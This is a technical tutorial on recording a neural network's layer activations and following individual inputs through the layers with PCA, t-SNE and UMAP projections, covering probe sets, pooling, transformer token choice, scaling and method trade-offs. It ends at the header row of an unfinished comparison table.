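# Following individual examples through the layers of a neural network with low-dimensional projections

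## What a layer's activations are and how to record them

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function made up of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, computes a new list from it and passes that on, until the last layer produces an answer, such as the name of the object in a photograph. People can inspect the photograph and the answer, but the lists in between hold hundreds or hundreds of thousands of numbers, and people learn little by reading them one by one.

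A common way to study these lists of activations is to reduce each one to a few coordinates and plot it as a dot, so that each dot represents one input, such as a photograph or sentence. Plotting the same inputs at every layer lets a viewer follow a single photograph, or a whole group, from raw pixels to the final answer. *Visual Analytics in Deep Learning* (Hohman, Kahng and colleagues, 2018) surveyed visual methods for neural networks, including this one, diagrams of a network's wiring, line charts of its training, and heatmaps that mark the pixels behind a decision. Most of the work it covered dealt with image classifiers, with language models coming later.

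### What a layer computes

A layer consists of neurons, and each neuron does a small sum. In the notation of Rauber, Fadel and colleagues (2016), in *Visualizing the Hidden Activity of Artificial Neural Networks*, neuron *j* first computes

z_j = b_j + Σ_k w_jk · a_k

where a_k is the output of neuron *k* in the layer before, w_jk is the weight on that output and b_j is a constant, the bias. Training sets the weights and biases. The neuron then puts z_j through a fixed function, the nonlinearity. A common one is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero.

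Suppose a layer has two neurons and the previous layer outputs 2 and 1. The first neuron has weights 1 and −1 and no bias, so its sum is 1. The second has weights −1 and 0.5 and a bias of 0.5, so its sum is −1. After the ReLU, the layer outputs 1 and 0. These two numbers can be plotted as a point on a plane, with one axis for each neuron.

A layer of 512 neurons works the same way, except that the point lies in a space with 512 axes. Nobody can picture such a space, but the distance between two points is calculated as it is in two dimensions, by squaring the difference on each axis, adding the squares and taking the square root. If two inputs lie close together, every neuron in the layer gives nearly the same output for both. In a network that runs strictly from one layer to the next, the later layers receive no information about the input except these outputs.

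An input's *activations* at a layer are the vector of numbers that the layer outputs for it. The layer's *representation* of a set of inputs is their arrangement in its activation space. Each layer arranges the same inputs differently, and the projections are used to show those differences.

### One matrix per layer, one row per input

To record a network's representations, a researcher runs a fixed set of *n* inputs, the *probe set*, through the network and saves every layer's output. For a layer with *p* neurons, the result is a table of *n* rows and *p* columns, the *activation matrix*. A single run over the probe set produces one such matrix for each layer.

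Row *i* corresponds to the same input in every layer's table. If row 212 is a photograph of a spaniel in the table for layer 3, it is the same photograph in the table for layer 17, and in a table from a different network that has processed the same photographs. Only the rows match across tables. The widths differ, and column 40 of one layer is generally unrelated to column 40 of the next. In *Probing neural networks with t-SNE, class-specific projections and a guided tour*, Hoyt and Owen (2021) write this as a matrix X that changes, along with its width, from layer to layer, and a list of class labels Y that stays the same.

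The rows therefore have to stay in the same order in every run. If a data loader shuffles the images between two runs, the rows no longer match, but no error message appears and each resulting picture still looks plausible on its own. Random cropping causes a similar problem because it changes each image slightly from run to run. Dropout, which switches off neurons at random during training, also has to be off. It also helps to save an identifier for each row, along with its label and the network's prediction, because a dot is of little use if nobody can trace it back to its image.

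A similarity index such as CKA takes two activation matrices and returns a single number that measures how similar the two representations are. A plot of the same matrices, with one point per input, shows which inputs are positioned differently in the two representations.

### The procedure in outline

1. Choose a network and a probe set.
2. Run the probe set through the network and save one activation matrix per layer.
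3. Project each matrix to a few dimensions, for example 2 or 15 numbers per input. The new coordinates are the layer's *embedding*.
4. Align the embeddings, so that an arbitrary rotation or mirror image between two layers does not look like movement.
5. Draw the points. An embedding with more than two dimensions needs several flat views, or an animation such as the Grand Tour, which turns the points smoothly and shows a changing sequence of views.
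6. Measure how far near neighbours in the picture agree with near neighbours in the activations.
7. Interpret the movement, and go back to the activations wherever the conclusion matters.

The method developed mainly between 2015 and 2021. Olah (2015), in *Visualizing Representations*, plotted hidden layers of digit classifiers and a translation network, and remarked that such plots were already fairly common. In 2016 Rauber and colleagues studied the plots in their own right, using the same test images at every layer. Li, Zhao and Scheidegger (2020), in *Visualizing Neural Networks with the Grand Tour*, added animated linear views and a way to align consecutive layers. Li and Scheidegger (2021), in *Comparing Deep Neural Nets with UMAP Tour*, applied a nonlinear projection to 15 dimensions before the Grand Tour and aligned any two layers, even from different networks. The approach is still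 in use in *dtour* (2026), which describes a tour of four text models' representations of 3 million titles and abstracts of research papers.

Steps 3 to 7 all work on the matrices from step 2, and a poor choice there is hard to repair afterwards.

### Which inputs to use

Researchers usually record activations for inputs that the network did not train on. Hoyt and Owen's results illustrate why. They recorded fifteen layers of an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, and fitted a simple classifier to the activations at each layer. Accuracy on training images reached 100% by the fifth recorded layer, while accuracy on test images kept rising until the eighth. Part of that gap arose because the added classifiers also learned from training images. Even so, a picture of training images alone could suggest that the network finished separating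 the classes several layers earlier than it did.

Recording activations for both training and test images can reveal overfitting, which appears in this kind of plot as test points that are visibly more mixed than the training points. Li, Zhao and Scheidegger saw this for CIFAR-10 when they saved activations for a subset of each.

The probe set may also come from a different source than the training data. Li and Scheidegger examined GoogLeNet, a 2014 image classifier, first with validation images from ImageNet, the large photograph collection it is usually trained on, and then with face photographs that were not part of its training. Familiar images show how the network processes the kinds of input it was trained on, while unfamiliar ones show where it places inputs it has no label for. A tidy cluster of unfamiliar images is harder to interpret, since it may reflect only a shared background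 or camera.

Whatever the source of the inputs, a picture shows only the activations they produce. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019) notes that *activation atlases*, large maps that combine many activations, show only activations that occur within the distribution of the sampled data. If the probe set has no night-time photographs, the absence of a night-time cluster is not evidence that the network wouldn't form one. Class proportions also matter, so a probe set that is half dogs gives a picture largely about dogs. PCA, a linear projection, picks the directions in which the points vary most, and Li, Zhao and Scheidegger point out that with unbalanced classes it will favour the directions of the larger ones.

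A few thousand examples is a sensible start for a static plot, though rare cases may then appear as only two or three dots. Rauber and colleagues used 2,000 random test images for each dataset, and the only reason they gave was legibility. Li, Zhao and Scheidegger cut their layer-by-layer demonstration to 500 examples so that it would load in a browser. Li and Scheidegger show 50,000 at once, in an interface with zoom and filters.

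### Before or after the nonlinearity

Most software can save either a neuron's sum z_j or its output after the nonlinearity, and projections of the two can look quite different. In the two-neuron example, the sums were 1 and −1. Another input might produce sums of 1 and −5. The two inputs are separate points before the ReLU, but both are at (1, 0) after it, so no projection of the outputs can separate them.

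Recording after the nonlinearity captures what the next layer receives. If the ReLU has erased a difference between examples, the rest of the network cannot use it, and a picture that still shows it would be misleading. (Networks with skip connections are an exception, because they carry a layer's input around it.) The advantage of recording the sums before the nonlinearity is that they are a linear function of the previous layer's output, apart from the bias, and the alignment method of Li, Zhao and Scheidegger depends on that.

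The nonlinearity also affects the shape of the plot, as Olah showed with very small layers. A sigmoid maps every sum to a value between 0 and 1 and tends to give values near the two ends, so the points gather at the corners of a high-dimensional cube and a PCA plot looks like the cube's shadow. ReLU outputs are often zero, so points pile up at the origin and along the axes, and the plot shows spouts running outward from one spot. A reader unaware of this could mistake the spouts for groups in the data. These shapes are much fainter in layers with hundreds of neurons.

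The choice matters most at the last layer of a classifier, where the softmax function turns the sums into positive scores that add up to one. Li, Zhao and Scheidegger altered 89 images of the digit 8 step by step until the network classified them as 0. In the softmax scores, the altered images were at the corner for class 0 with the real zeros, but in the sums just before the softmax, they formed a separate sheet close to the boundary between the two classes. The sums are therefore more useful to record for questions about confidence or borderline cases.

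"The output of layer 12" can be ambiguous because a single block may contain several operations, each with its own output. In the CIFAR-10 network that Hoyt and Owen used, a block contains a convolution, a ReLU, a normalisation step and then dropout or pooling. For ResNet50, which has 177 layers by their count, they recorded only the outputs of its sixteen main blocks. Recording at the same position in every block keeps the sequence comparable. If the position alternates between blocks, points can appear to jump back and forth for that reason alone.

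### Convolutional layers: flatten or pool

A convolutional layer applies the same small set of neurons to each window of the image. Its output is a grid with a height, a width and one channel for each kind of neuron. The grid has to be converted to a single list to get one row per image.

*Flattening* writes out every value, height × width × channels of them. It keeps the location of everything, and it is expensive. Li and Scheidegger's "15-Inception" layer in GoogLeNet has 40,768 values per image. That agrees with a block in *Going Deeper with Convolutions* (2014), the paper that introduced the network, which lists an output of 7 × 7 positions and 832 channels. At 4 bytes a value, 50,000 images need

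50,000 × 40,768 × 4 ≈ 8.2 billion bytes,

or about 8.2 GB for one layer. An earlier block in the same network has a 14 × 14 grid with 832 channels, which makes 163,072 values per image and 32.6 GB for the same photographs.

*Average pooling* replaces neighbouring grid positions with their mean, channel by channel. Averaging the whole 7 × 7 grid leaves 832 values per image and shrinks the 8.2 GB to about 166 MB. Pooling can also be partial, as when averaging over 2 × 2 squares turns the 14 × 14 grid into a 7 × 7 one. Li and Scheidegger partially reduced their activations, from hundreds of thousands of values to a few tens of thousands, because fitting UMAP, the nonlinear projection they used, to the full list took too long.

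Besides speed, flattening and pooling differ in whether they preserve position. Suppose one photograph shows a dog on the left and another shows the same dog on the right. In the flattened list the dog's values fall in different columns, so the two photographs can lie far apart. After averaging over the whole grid, they nearly coincide. A projection of flattened activations may therefore group images by composition when the viewer expects them grouped by content, while a projection of fully pooled activations cannot show composition. When a cluster in a flattened layer seems to share a layout more than a subject, pooling the same activations and projecting them again is a quick way to check whether layout explains the cluster. The result of pooling also depends on whether the values are recorded before or after the ReLU, because positive and negative values cancel in an average of the sums,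 but ReLU outputs are never negative.

One simple approach is to record only the fully connected layers, whose output is already a plain list of numbers. Rauber and colleagues did this with their convolutional networks, but it leaves out the convolutional layers, which do most of the visual processing.

### Transformers: which token

A transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a separate vector for each token at every layer. A text of 1,024 tokens therefore has 1,024 vectors per layer, and the researcher has to choose which one represents the text.

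The last token is a natural candidate in models such as GPT-2 and LLaMa, which generate text from left to right. Information in these models flows only forward, so only the last position can draw on the whole text. The model also uses the vector at that position to predict the next token, and the picture will reflect this. Olah saw what may be an early example in an older, recurrent translation network. He recorded the network's vector for each English sentence right after the end-of-sentence symbol and found that the plot grouped sentences mainly by their first word. One explanation he offered is that the network is then about to produce the first word of the translation. Recording the vectors one step later might well have produced a different map.

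Recording activations at the first token is nearly always a mistake. The vector there depends only on the token itself, so it is the same for all texts that open with the same token. Texts given to LLaMa are meant to begin with a special start marker, and with that marker added, recording position 0 produces *n* identical rows, which plot as a single dot. When short texts are padded to a common length, the final position may hold padding, and the plot then separates short texts from long ones. Recording the last real token of each text avoids this.

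Averaging the activations over all tokens avoids having to choose one position and gives a steadier vector, but it blurs what happens at individual words. Plotting every token separately keeps that detail, but each dot then represents a token in its context rather than a whole text. If the question is about one word, such as how a model treats "bank" in different sentences, the activations to record are those at that word's position.

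### Transformers: the residual stream or what each block adds

A transformer is a stack of blocks, each with two parts. Attention moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes each token on its own. Each part reads from a vector called the *residual stream* and adds its output to that vector instead of replacing it. After ten blocks, the residual stream is the sum of the original vector and twenty outputs, two from each block.

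Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo (2025), in *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction*, recorded activations at six points in every block. The first three were the output of the normalisation step before attention, the output of attention, and the residual stream after attention's output was added to it. The other three were the corresponding points for the MLP.

The residual stream is usually a better record for following an example through the network than the separate outputs of the attention and MLP parts. It has the same width and axes at every layer, so one projection can serve all layers, and a point moves only because a block has added something. But the stream accumulates every block's output, so a modest but interesting addition in block 20 can be hidden by the sum of the nineteen before it, and a pattern visible at block 20 may have been there since block 3.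 Recording the output of each attention and MLP part shows only what that part contributed, not the example's resulting position.

Storage is again a constraint. Ning and colleagues ran 64 passages of 2,048 tokens through LLaMa, which produced 131,072 vectors of 4,096 numbers at each recording place. With six places in each of 32 blocks, that would take about 412 GB at 4 bytes per number. They used PCA to reduce the vectors to 512 numbers before plotting, but measured lengths on the full vectors.

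### Centring and scaling

Centring means subtracting each column's mean from that column, so that the points are centred on the origin. Hoyt and Owen do this at every layer before PCA. Without centring, if the points lie far from the origin, the first PCA axis mostly records their shared offset, and one of the plot's two dimensions shows a number that is almost the same for every input. Ning and colleagues deliberately leave centring out so that the origin keeps its place in the plot and directions from it keep their meaning. Centring makes no difference to t-SNE and UMAP with ordinary distances, which do not change when all points shift together, but it does with cosine distance, which compares the angles of vectors as seen from the origin.

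Activations can be scaled by column or by row. Dividing each column by its standard deviation gives all neurons equal weight, which helps when one neuron's outputs are a hundred times larger than the rest. It also magnifies neurons that hardly vary, so their noise counts as much as the variation in other neurons. Dividing each row by its length turns every activation vector into a unit vector, which keeps its direction but discards its strength. An input that excites a set of neurons weakly then gets the same vector as one that excites them strongly in the same proportions.

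Without scaling, a single outlier can hide the structure in the rest of the data. If 999 inputs have coordinates between −10 and 10 along some axis and one input lies at 3,000, a plot 1,000 pixels wide squeezes the 999 into about 7 pixels. PCA makes this worse because its first component follows the direction of greatest variance. The outlier contributes roughly 9 million to the sum of squares along that axis, and all the other inputs together contribute at most 100,000, so the first component turns towards the outlier. The plot then shows a dot at the far edge and one dense blot that may contain every cluster of interest.

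In language models, the vector at the first position tends to be far longer than the rest, so Ning and colleagues leave it out of most of their plots. When they keep it, they first scale all vectors to unit length, and for UMAP they use cosine distance. They also use unit vectors when they put many layers into one PCA plot, because the later layers have longer vectors and would otherwise account for nearly all the visible spread.

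The projection itself can also produce a blot. Some of their UMAP runs on LLaMa threw a few points far out and compressed everything else even with cosine distance, which ignores length. Of the six runs they show, two were moderately squeezed, one badly, and three not at all. The quickest way to find the cause is to compute the length of every row before projecting. A handful of rows many times longer than the median suggests a problem in the recording, while a narrow range of lengths suggests the projection is responsible.

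## Projecting one layer with PCA, t-SNE or UMAP

An activation matrix has hundreds or thousands of columns, and a projection replaces them with a few coordinates per input. Most researchers use PCA, t-SNE or UMAP for this. PCA is linear and preserves as much of the points' overall spread as possible. t-SNE and UMAP are nonlinear and are designed to keep each point's nearest neighbours close, but they preserve longer distances less accurately. All three take one activation matrix and return one embedding, with the rows in the same order.

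### PCA

Principal component analysis finds the directions in activation space along which the inputs vary most and uses them as new axes.

1. Subtract each column's mean. Call the centred matrix X, with n rows and p columns.
2. Compute the singular value decomposition X = U S Vᵀ. Each column of V is a direction in activation space, with one weight per neuron, and the directions are perpendicular to one another. The diagonal of S holds the singular values s₁ ≥ s₂ ≥ …, which measure how widely the inputs spread along each direction.
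3. Keep the first few columns of V, for example two, and multiply X by them. The product is the embedding.

Direction k accounts for this share of the total variance:

s_k² / Σ_m s_m²

For example, four inputs might have centred activations of (2, 2), (−2, −2), (1, −1) and (−1, 1) in a layer of two neurons. These points spread most along the diagonal on which both activations rise together. The singular values are 4 and 2, so this diagonal accounts for 16/20, or 80%, of the variance. Keeping only that direction puts the inputs at 2.83, −2.83, 0 and 0. The last two now coincide, although their original activations are 2.83 apart.

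PCA can shorten the distance between two points, because it drops the directions perpendicular to the plot, but it can't lengthen it. If both axes have the same scale, two points that are far apart in the plot are therefore at least that far apart in the activations, but two points that are close in the plot may be far apart in the activations. The axes can be interpreted, because each column of V gives the weight of every neuron along one axis. A researcher can add a new input without moving any existing point by subtracting the same means and multiplying by the same columns of V.

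The share of variance that the first two principal components keep depends heavily on the data. In their review *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data*, De Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues (2025) projected 485,900 paragraphs from the Simple English Wikipedia, each of which a language model had turned into 768 numbers. The first two components kept 6.6% of the variance, and the plot was a fuzzy cloud. For gene activity in mouse brain cells, which they had already reduced to 50 components, the figure was 49.1%. The text vectors are more like a language model's activations than the gene data are. PCA software reports this share, and it belongs in the caption of any PCA plot.

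### t-SNE

*Visualizing Data using t-SNE* (van der Maaten and Hinton, 2008) introduced t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding (t-SNE). The method converts the distances between activations into probabilities, does the same for the distances between points in the picture, and moves those points to make the two sets of probabilities match as closely as possible.

For the activations, the method computes a probability that input i would pick input j as its neighbour:

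p_j|i = exp(−‖x_i − x_j‖² / 2σ_i²) / Σ_k≠i exp(−‖x_i − x_k‖² / 2σ_i²)

Here ‖x_i − x_j‖ is the distance between the two activation vectors, and σ_i is the width of a bell curve centred on input i. The user sets a *perplexity*, and the software searches for the σ_i that produces it for each input. Perplexity is 2^H, where H = −Σ_j p_j|i log₂ p_j|i is the entropy of the probabilities. An input with 30 equally likely neighbours and no others has a perplexity of 30, so the setting is a rough count of neighbours. Typical values run from 5 to 50.

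The two directions of each pair generally disagree, so the method averages them:

p_ij = (p_j|i + p_i|j) / 2n

This also gives outliers some influence. An input far from all the others is not a likely neighbour of any of them, but it still has likely neighbours of its own, and these constrain its position.

For the picture, with y_i as the position of input i, the similarity follows a different curve:

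q_ij = (1 + ‖y_i − y_j‖²)⁻¹ / Σ_k≠l (1 + ‖y_k − y_l‖²)⁻¹

This curve is a Student t-distribution, the source of the "t" in the name, and it has a much heavier tail than a bell curve. Van der Maaten and Hinton use it to address what they call the crowding problem. In ten dimensions, eleven points can all be the same distance from one another, but in a plane only three can. Doubling the radius around a point gives four times the area in a plane and 1,024 times the volume in ten dimensions. A point can therefore have far more points at a moderate distance from it than a plane can fit at that distance. The heavier tail allows them to be placed further out. Before normalisation, the bell curve exp(−d²) falls to 0.01 at a distance of about 2.1, while the t-SNE curve does so only at about 10.

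Finally, the method minimises the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of the mismatch between the two sets of probabilities:

C = Σ_i Σ_j p_ij log(p_ij / q_ij)

It does so by gradient descent, with the gradient

∂C/∂y_i = 4 Σ_j (p_ij − q_ij)(y_i − y_j)(1 + ‖y_i − y_j‖²)⁻¹

Each step moves the points against this gradient. This draws points i and j together if p_ij is larger than q_ij, meaning they are too far apart in the picture, and pushes them apart if p_ij is smaller.

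The divergence penalises separating true neighbours much more than placing unrelated points together. A pair of true neighbours that the picture separates, with p = 0.1 and q = 0.01, adds 0.23 to C, while an unrelated pair placed close together, with p = 0.01 and q = 0.1, contributes −0.02. Placing unrelated points together raises C only indirectly, because the q values sum to one and a higher q for one pair leaves less for the others. Minimising C therefore keeps neighbours together more reliably than it keeps unrelated points apart.

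The main setting, perplexity, controls roughly how many neighbours each input's probabilities depend on, and low values favour small groups. *Early exaggeration* multiplies all the p_ij at the start of the run, which pulls the clusters tight and leaves empty space for them to move through. Van der Maaten and Hinton used a factor of 4 for the first 50 of 1,000 steps. They started from random positions, so two runs could end in different layouts. Modern software often starts from a more informative layout, such as a PCA plot.

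### UMAP

McInnes, Healy and Melville (2018) derived Uniform Manifold Approximation and Projection (UMAP) from topology and category theory. In practice, it builds a graph that links each input to its near neighbours, then lays the graph out in a few dimensions.

For each input i, it finds the k nearest neighbours. It records the distance ρ_i to the nearest one and gives each neighbour j the weight

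w_i→j = exp(−max(0, d(x_i, x_j) − ρ_i) / σ_i)

where d(x_i, x_j) is the distance between the two inputs. It sets σ_i so that the k weights add up to log₂ k. Suppose k is 3 and the neighbours are at distances 2, 3 and 5. Then ρ_i is 2, the nearest neighbour gets a weight of 1, and the other two get about 0.48 and 0.11, for a total of log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58.

As in t-SNE, the weight from i to j can differ from the weight from j to i. UMAP combines them:

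w_ij = w_i→j + w_j→i − w_i→j · w_j→i

Weights of 0.8 and 0.5 become 0.9. This is the formula for the probability that at least one of two independent events happens.

In the embedding, the similarity of two points at a distance r is

v_ij = 1 / (1 + a r^(2b))

When a = b = 1, this is t-SNE's curve before normalisation. The software fits a and b to the *min-dist* setting so that similarity stays close to 1 up to that distance and decays beyond it.

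UMAP's stated aim is to minimise the cross-entropy between the weights w and the similarities v. Leaving out a constant, that is

C = −Σ_ij [ w_ij log v_ij + (1 − w_ij) log(1 − v_ij) ]

The term with log v_ij favours placing linked points close together, and the term with log(1 − v_ij) favours placing unlinked points far apart. Differentiating the curve gives the two forces on point i:

attraction = −w_ij · 2ab r^(2b−2) / (1 + a r^(2b)) · (y_i − y_j)

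repulsion = (1 − w_ij) · 2b / (r² (1 + a r^(2b))) · (y_i − y_j)

(The 2018 paper prints simpler expressions, which do not follow from this curve in general.)

Computing the repulsion for every pair would take too long. Instead, the software applies the attraction along the graph's links and, each time, pushes the point away from a few randomly drawn others. This shortcut changes what UMAP minimises. According to *On UMAP's true loss function* (2021), the effective weight on repulsion is

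(D_i + D_j) · m / 2n

where the stated formula has 1 − w_ij. D_i is the total weight of the links at input i, and m is the number of random points per attraction. *From t-SNE to UMAP with contrastive learning* (2022) approximates D_i as log k. With 15 neighbours, five random points and 50,000 inputs, the repulsion is then roughly 1/2,500 of what the stated formula implies. The shortcut turns out to be useful, because experiments in the same paper show that the stated loss pushes points apart too strongly. But the similarities in the picture no longer reproduce the weights in the graph, so nobody can convert a distance in a UMAP plot back into a link weight.

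The number of neighbours, k, sets the scale of the structure that UMAP shows. Small values bring out fine detail but tend to break the data into many pieces, while large values show the broad layout and average out the detail. When McInnes and colleagues ran UMAP with few neighbours on points drawn at random from a solid cube, it produced apparent structure where there was none. They also advise care with fewer than 500 inputs, because the approximations that make UMAP fast can then degrade the result. The min-dist setting, which they call essentially aesthetic, controls how tightly points can pack.

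### Which distances to trust after t-SNE or UMAP

A t-SNE or UMAP plot mainly shows which points are near one another, and only approximately. Checking whether those points are really neighbors in the layer takes separate measurements.

The size of a cluster in a t-SNE or UMAP plot is poor evidence of how spread out its members are in the activations. In the UMAP example, neighbours at distances 2, 3 and 5 received weights of 1, 0.48 and 0.11. Neighbours at 20, 30 and 50 would receive the same weights, because ρ_i and σ_i grow with the distances. The σ_i in t-SNE has the same effect. A tight group of nearly identical photographs and a loose group ten times as wide can therefore appear the same size. Ghojogh, Ghodsi and Karray (2021), in *Uniform Manifold Approximation and Projection (UMAP) and its Variants*, describe DensMAP, a variant that aims to preserve these differences in density.

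The spacing between clusters is also weak evidence. If no links connect two clusters, UMAP only pushes them apart, and their final distance depends partly on their starting positions. De Bodt and colleagues explain that UMAP also leaves more white space around clusters than t-SNE does, because its stronger attraction makes them more compact. The horizontal and vertical axes mean nothing by themselves in either method.

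De Bodt and colleagues also scored six methods on four datasets. t-SNE preserved local structure best, while PCA and multidimensional scaling, which reproduces all pairwise distances as closely as possible, preserved global structure best.

### The case for linear projections

To follow inputs through a network, a viewer has to compare one picture with the next. Li, Zhao and Scheidegger argue for linear projections for this reason in *Visualizing Neural Networks with the Grand Tour*. They rely on the principle of *data-visual correspondence*, which is that the size of a change in the picture should reflect the size of the change in the data.

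A fixed linear projection largely satisfies this by construction. If P is the projection matrix and an input's activations change from x to x + δ, its position changes from xP to xP + δP, and the other points stay where they were. The plot doesn't show changes that lie entirely in the directions P drops, a drawback of any linear projection to two dimensions. In t-SNE and UMAP, each point's position depends on all the others, so a change in one class can rearrange the whole plot.

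Their main example is a small classifier of handwritten digits, trained on the MNIST dataset for 99 epochs (passes through the training data). The error curve went almost flat around epochs 14 and 21 and then dropped again. Plotting the error by class showed that this happened because the network had learned eight digits early but began to recognise 1 only at epoch 14 and 7 only at epoch 21.

They then looked for the same events in plots of the softmax layer, which has ten scores per image. In their linear projection, each class has a fixed position on the screen, and each image appears at the average of these positions, weighted by its ten scores. This projection clearly shows the 1s moving to their class's position at epoch 14 and the 7s moving to theirs at epoch 21. The moves are hard to find in t-SNE, UMAP and Dynamic t-SNE, a variant of t-SNE that fits the time steps jointly to reduce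 jumps. In the UMAP plots, a cluster of 1s at the bottom becomes a tentacle-like shape between epochs 13 and 14, while everything else moves as well. The network had begun to settle by epoch 30, but the t-SNE and UMAP plots still changed considerably across epochs 30, 31 and 32.

In another example, a classifier of clothing photographs confuses sandals, sneakers and ankle boots, which form a triangle in the linear projection. An image that the network scores as half sandal and half sneaker falls midway between those two corners, and one scored equally as all three falls in the middle of the triangle. By the later epochs most images were near the edges, so most confusions were between two classes. UMAP isolated the three classes from the rest but did not show whether a confusion involved two of them or all three. t-SNE separated the classes incorrectly, possibly because of a badly chosen setting.

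De Bodt and colleagues found something similar in genetic data from 3,450 people. UMAP and t-SNE could place a person with ancestry from two continents inside one cluster rather than between two, which exaggerates how separate the groups are. PCA placed people from Central and South America, who often have mixed ancestry, between the clusters.

The digit experiment is weaker evidence than it looks. Li, Zhao and Scheidegger already knew which digits to watch when they arranged their linear projection. The softmax layer also has only ten axes, each with a clear meaning, which is rarely true of hidden layers. Some of the movement in the nonlinear plots may come from random variation between runs, which repeated runs on a single epoch would reveal. The researchers also relied on their own side-by-side comparison of pictures to conclude that the events are hard to see in those plots. Linear projections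 can be ambiguous too. If the ten class positions are arranged around a circle, an image split evenly between two opposite classes lands in the centre, and so does an image split evenly among all ten.

PCA has drawbacks too. In a softmax layer with balanced classes, the points vary about equally in many directions, and Li, Zhao and Scheidegger found that the first two components were not substantially better than the third. They used the Grand Tour instead. Refitting PCA at every epoch also loses the correspondence, because P then changes along with the data. Fitting it once and reusing the same P avoids this.

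### The case for nonlinear projections of large layers

A year later, two of the same three authors, Li and Scheidegger, defended nonlinear methods for larger networks. They argue that PCA may need many dimensions to cover the variance of a layer with hundreds of thousands of values. Their display ran in a web browser and had to redraw the points about 60 times a second, which limited the number of dimensions it could handle. Under such a limit, PCA discards everything beyond the last component it keeps, whereas UMAP can use the available dimensions more flexibly.

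For vectors representing Wikipedia paragraphs, two principal components kept 6.6% of the variance and showed little, while t-SNE and UMAP plots of the same vectors showed clusters for recognisable topics such as video games and mathematics. Van der Maaten and Hinton classified images of digits by the label of each image's nearest neighbour. They got 5.75% wrong using all 784 pixel values and 5.13% wrong using only the two coordinates from a version of t-SNE. Two dimensions were enough to keep the neighbours that mattered for this task, but the result doesn't show that longer distances in the plot are reliable.

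The two positions differ less than they seem to, because Li, Zhao and Scheidegger had already recommended linear methods when geometry matters, as with an image halfway between two classes, and nonlinear methods for finding clusters. They had also suggested combining the two, which Li and Scheidegger did by using UMAP to reduce the activations to 15 dimensions and viewing the result through linear projections. The correspondence then holds only between the 15-dimensional embedding and the screen, because refitting UMAP to the activations can still rearrange the whole embedding.

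### How many dimensions

A two-dimensional projection fits on a screen, but some shapes don't fit into two or even three dimensions. Li and Scheidegger illustrate this with a Klein bottle, a closed surface with no inside or outside. In three dimensions it has to pass through itself. In four it doesn't, much as two crossing lines on paper can avoid each other if one of them rises off the page. When they used UMAP to embed points from a Klein bottle in three dimensions, UMAP's repulsion between points tore the surface apart near the crossing. In four dimensions the surface stayed whole. Earlier research suggests that small patches of natural photographs may form a Klein bottle, so the shape may also occur in real data.

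Any three-dimensional view of the intact surface still shows it passing through itself, although it does not do so in the four-dimensional embedding. A viewer needs several views to tell an apparent crossing from a real one.

Li and Scheidegger also measured how UMAP's loss changed with the number of dimensions on GoogLeNet activations. For a layer with 40,768 values per image, the loss fell a lot between two and four dimensions and a little more up to eight, then levelled off. The final softmax layer has only 1,000 values but needed more dimensions, and its loss was still falling at 19, the most they tried. This is probably because a confident classifier puts its images near 1,000 corners that are all equally far apart, and reproducing that arrangement exactly takes 999 dimensions.

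The best possible loss can only stay the same or fall as dimensions are added, because any two-dimensional layout also exists in four dimensions, with zeros in the added coordinates. The point where the loss levels off is more informative than the fall itself, because further dimensions then add little by UMAP's own measure. Li and Scheidegger chose 15 dimensions as a compromise between keeping structure and drawing the points fast enough. A researcher with a different network can repeat the test by fitting UMAP in 2, 4, 8 and 15 dimensions and comparing the losses.

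The number of output dimensions also limits the choice of method. The t-SNE software that McInnes and colleagues tested relied on a data structure that needs exponentially more computation as dimensions are added, while UMAP's running time barely changed. Speed matters less than it did for two-dimensional projections. On the 70,000 MNIST images, they reported 87 seconds for UMAP and 1,450 for a fast version of t-SNE in 2018, but de Bodt and colleagues now describe t-SNE software that handles tens of millions of points. Extra dimensions add almost no computation to PCA, and researchers commonly keep 10 to 100 before a further step. Van der Maaten and Hinton used PCA to reduce their data to 30 dimensions before running t-SNE, to save time and suppress noise. However, McInnes and colleagues warn that PCA destroys much of the structure in COIL-100, a set of photographs of 100 rotating objects.

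### Choosing a method

De Bodt and colleagues suggest that researchers first decide whether the embedding is for viewing or for further computation, whether the individual axes need a meaning, and whether they are interested in small clusters, large clusters or gradual change.

t-SNE and UMAP can mislead most when the data change gradually. In data on 20,300 cells from developing brain tissue, both methods emphasised separate clusters and hid the continuous progression with age. PHATE, which measures distances by random walks along the neighbour graph and reproduces those distances in the plot, showed the progression clearly. PHATE is not commonly used for neural network activations, but is a reasonable cross-check when inputs seem to form a path.

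Ordinary t-SNE and UMAP are awkward if new inputs will arrive later, because they produce coordinates for the existing points but no rule for placing another. *Parametric UMAP* trains a small neural network to turn activations into coordinates, using the same loss as UMAP. The mapping stays fixed after training, so new points can't move old ones. The same mapping could also show one layer at several epochs, or a transformer's residual stream at several blocks, since the width stays the same. However, activations unlike those used for fitting may land in arbitrary places, and because the mapping is nonlinear, equal changes in the activations aren't guaranteed to produce equal movements.

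*Comparison to UMAP*, part of the documentation for a parametric version called Glass Box UMAP, compares that version with standard UMAP on nine datasets, with ten runs of each. On eight datasets, the best-matching pair of runs looked very similar, and the worst-matching pair looked different but still plausible, as two runs of standard UMAP can. At its default settings, Glass Box UMAP failed to flatten the ninth, the Swiss roll, which is a sheet rolled up in three dimensions. These tests used small datasets and default settings, and de Bodt and colleagues note that researchers have only recently begun to study the effects of parametric versions systematically. Glass Box UMAP's small network is linear around each input, so the software can also calculate exactly how much each neuron contributed to a point's position.

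PaCMAP is another alternative to UMAP. In the form given in *Navigating the Effect of Parametrization for Dimensionality Reduction* (2024), its loss has one term for neighbours and one for more distant pairs. With r as the distance in the picture and D = 1 + r², they are

neighbours: D / (D + 10)

distant pairs: 1 / (D + 1)

each multiplied by a weight that changes during the run. The neighbour term rises from 0.09 for two coinciding points to 0.91 at a distance of 10, and can never exceed 1, so a few badly separated neighbours can't dominate the result. In the early steps, PaCMAP also uses pairs at intermediate distances. De Bodt and colleagues did not include it in their six-way comparison, so that comparison gives no reason to prefer it to UMAP. Its best use here may be as a second opinion on a pattern that appears in a UMAP plot.

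| Question | Method to try first | What to read in the result | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
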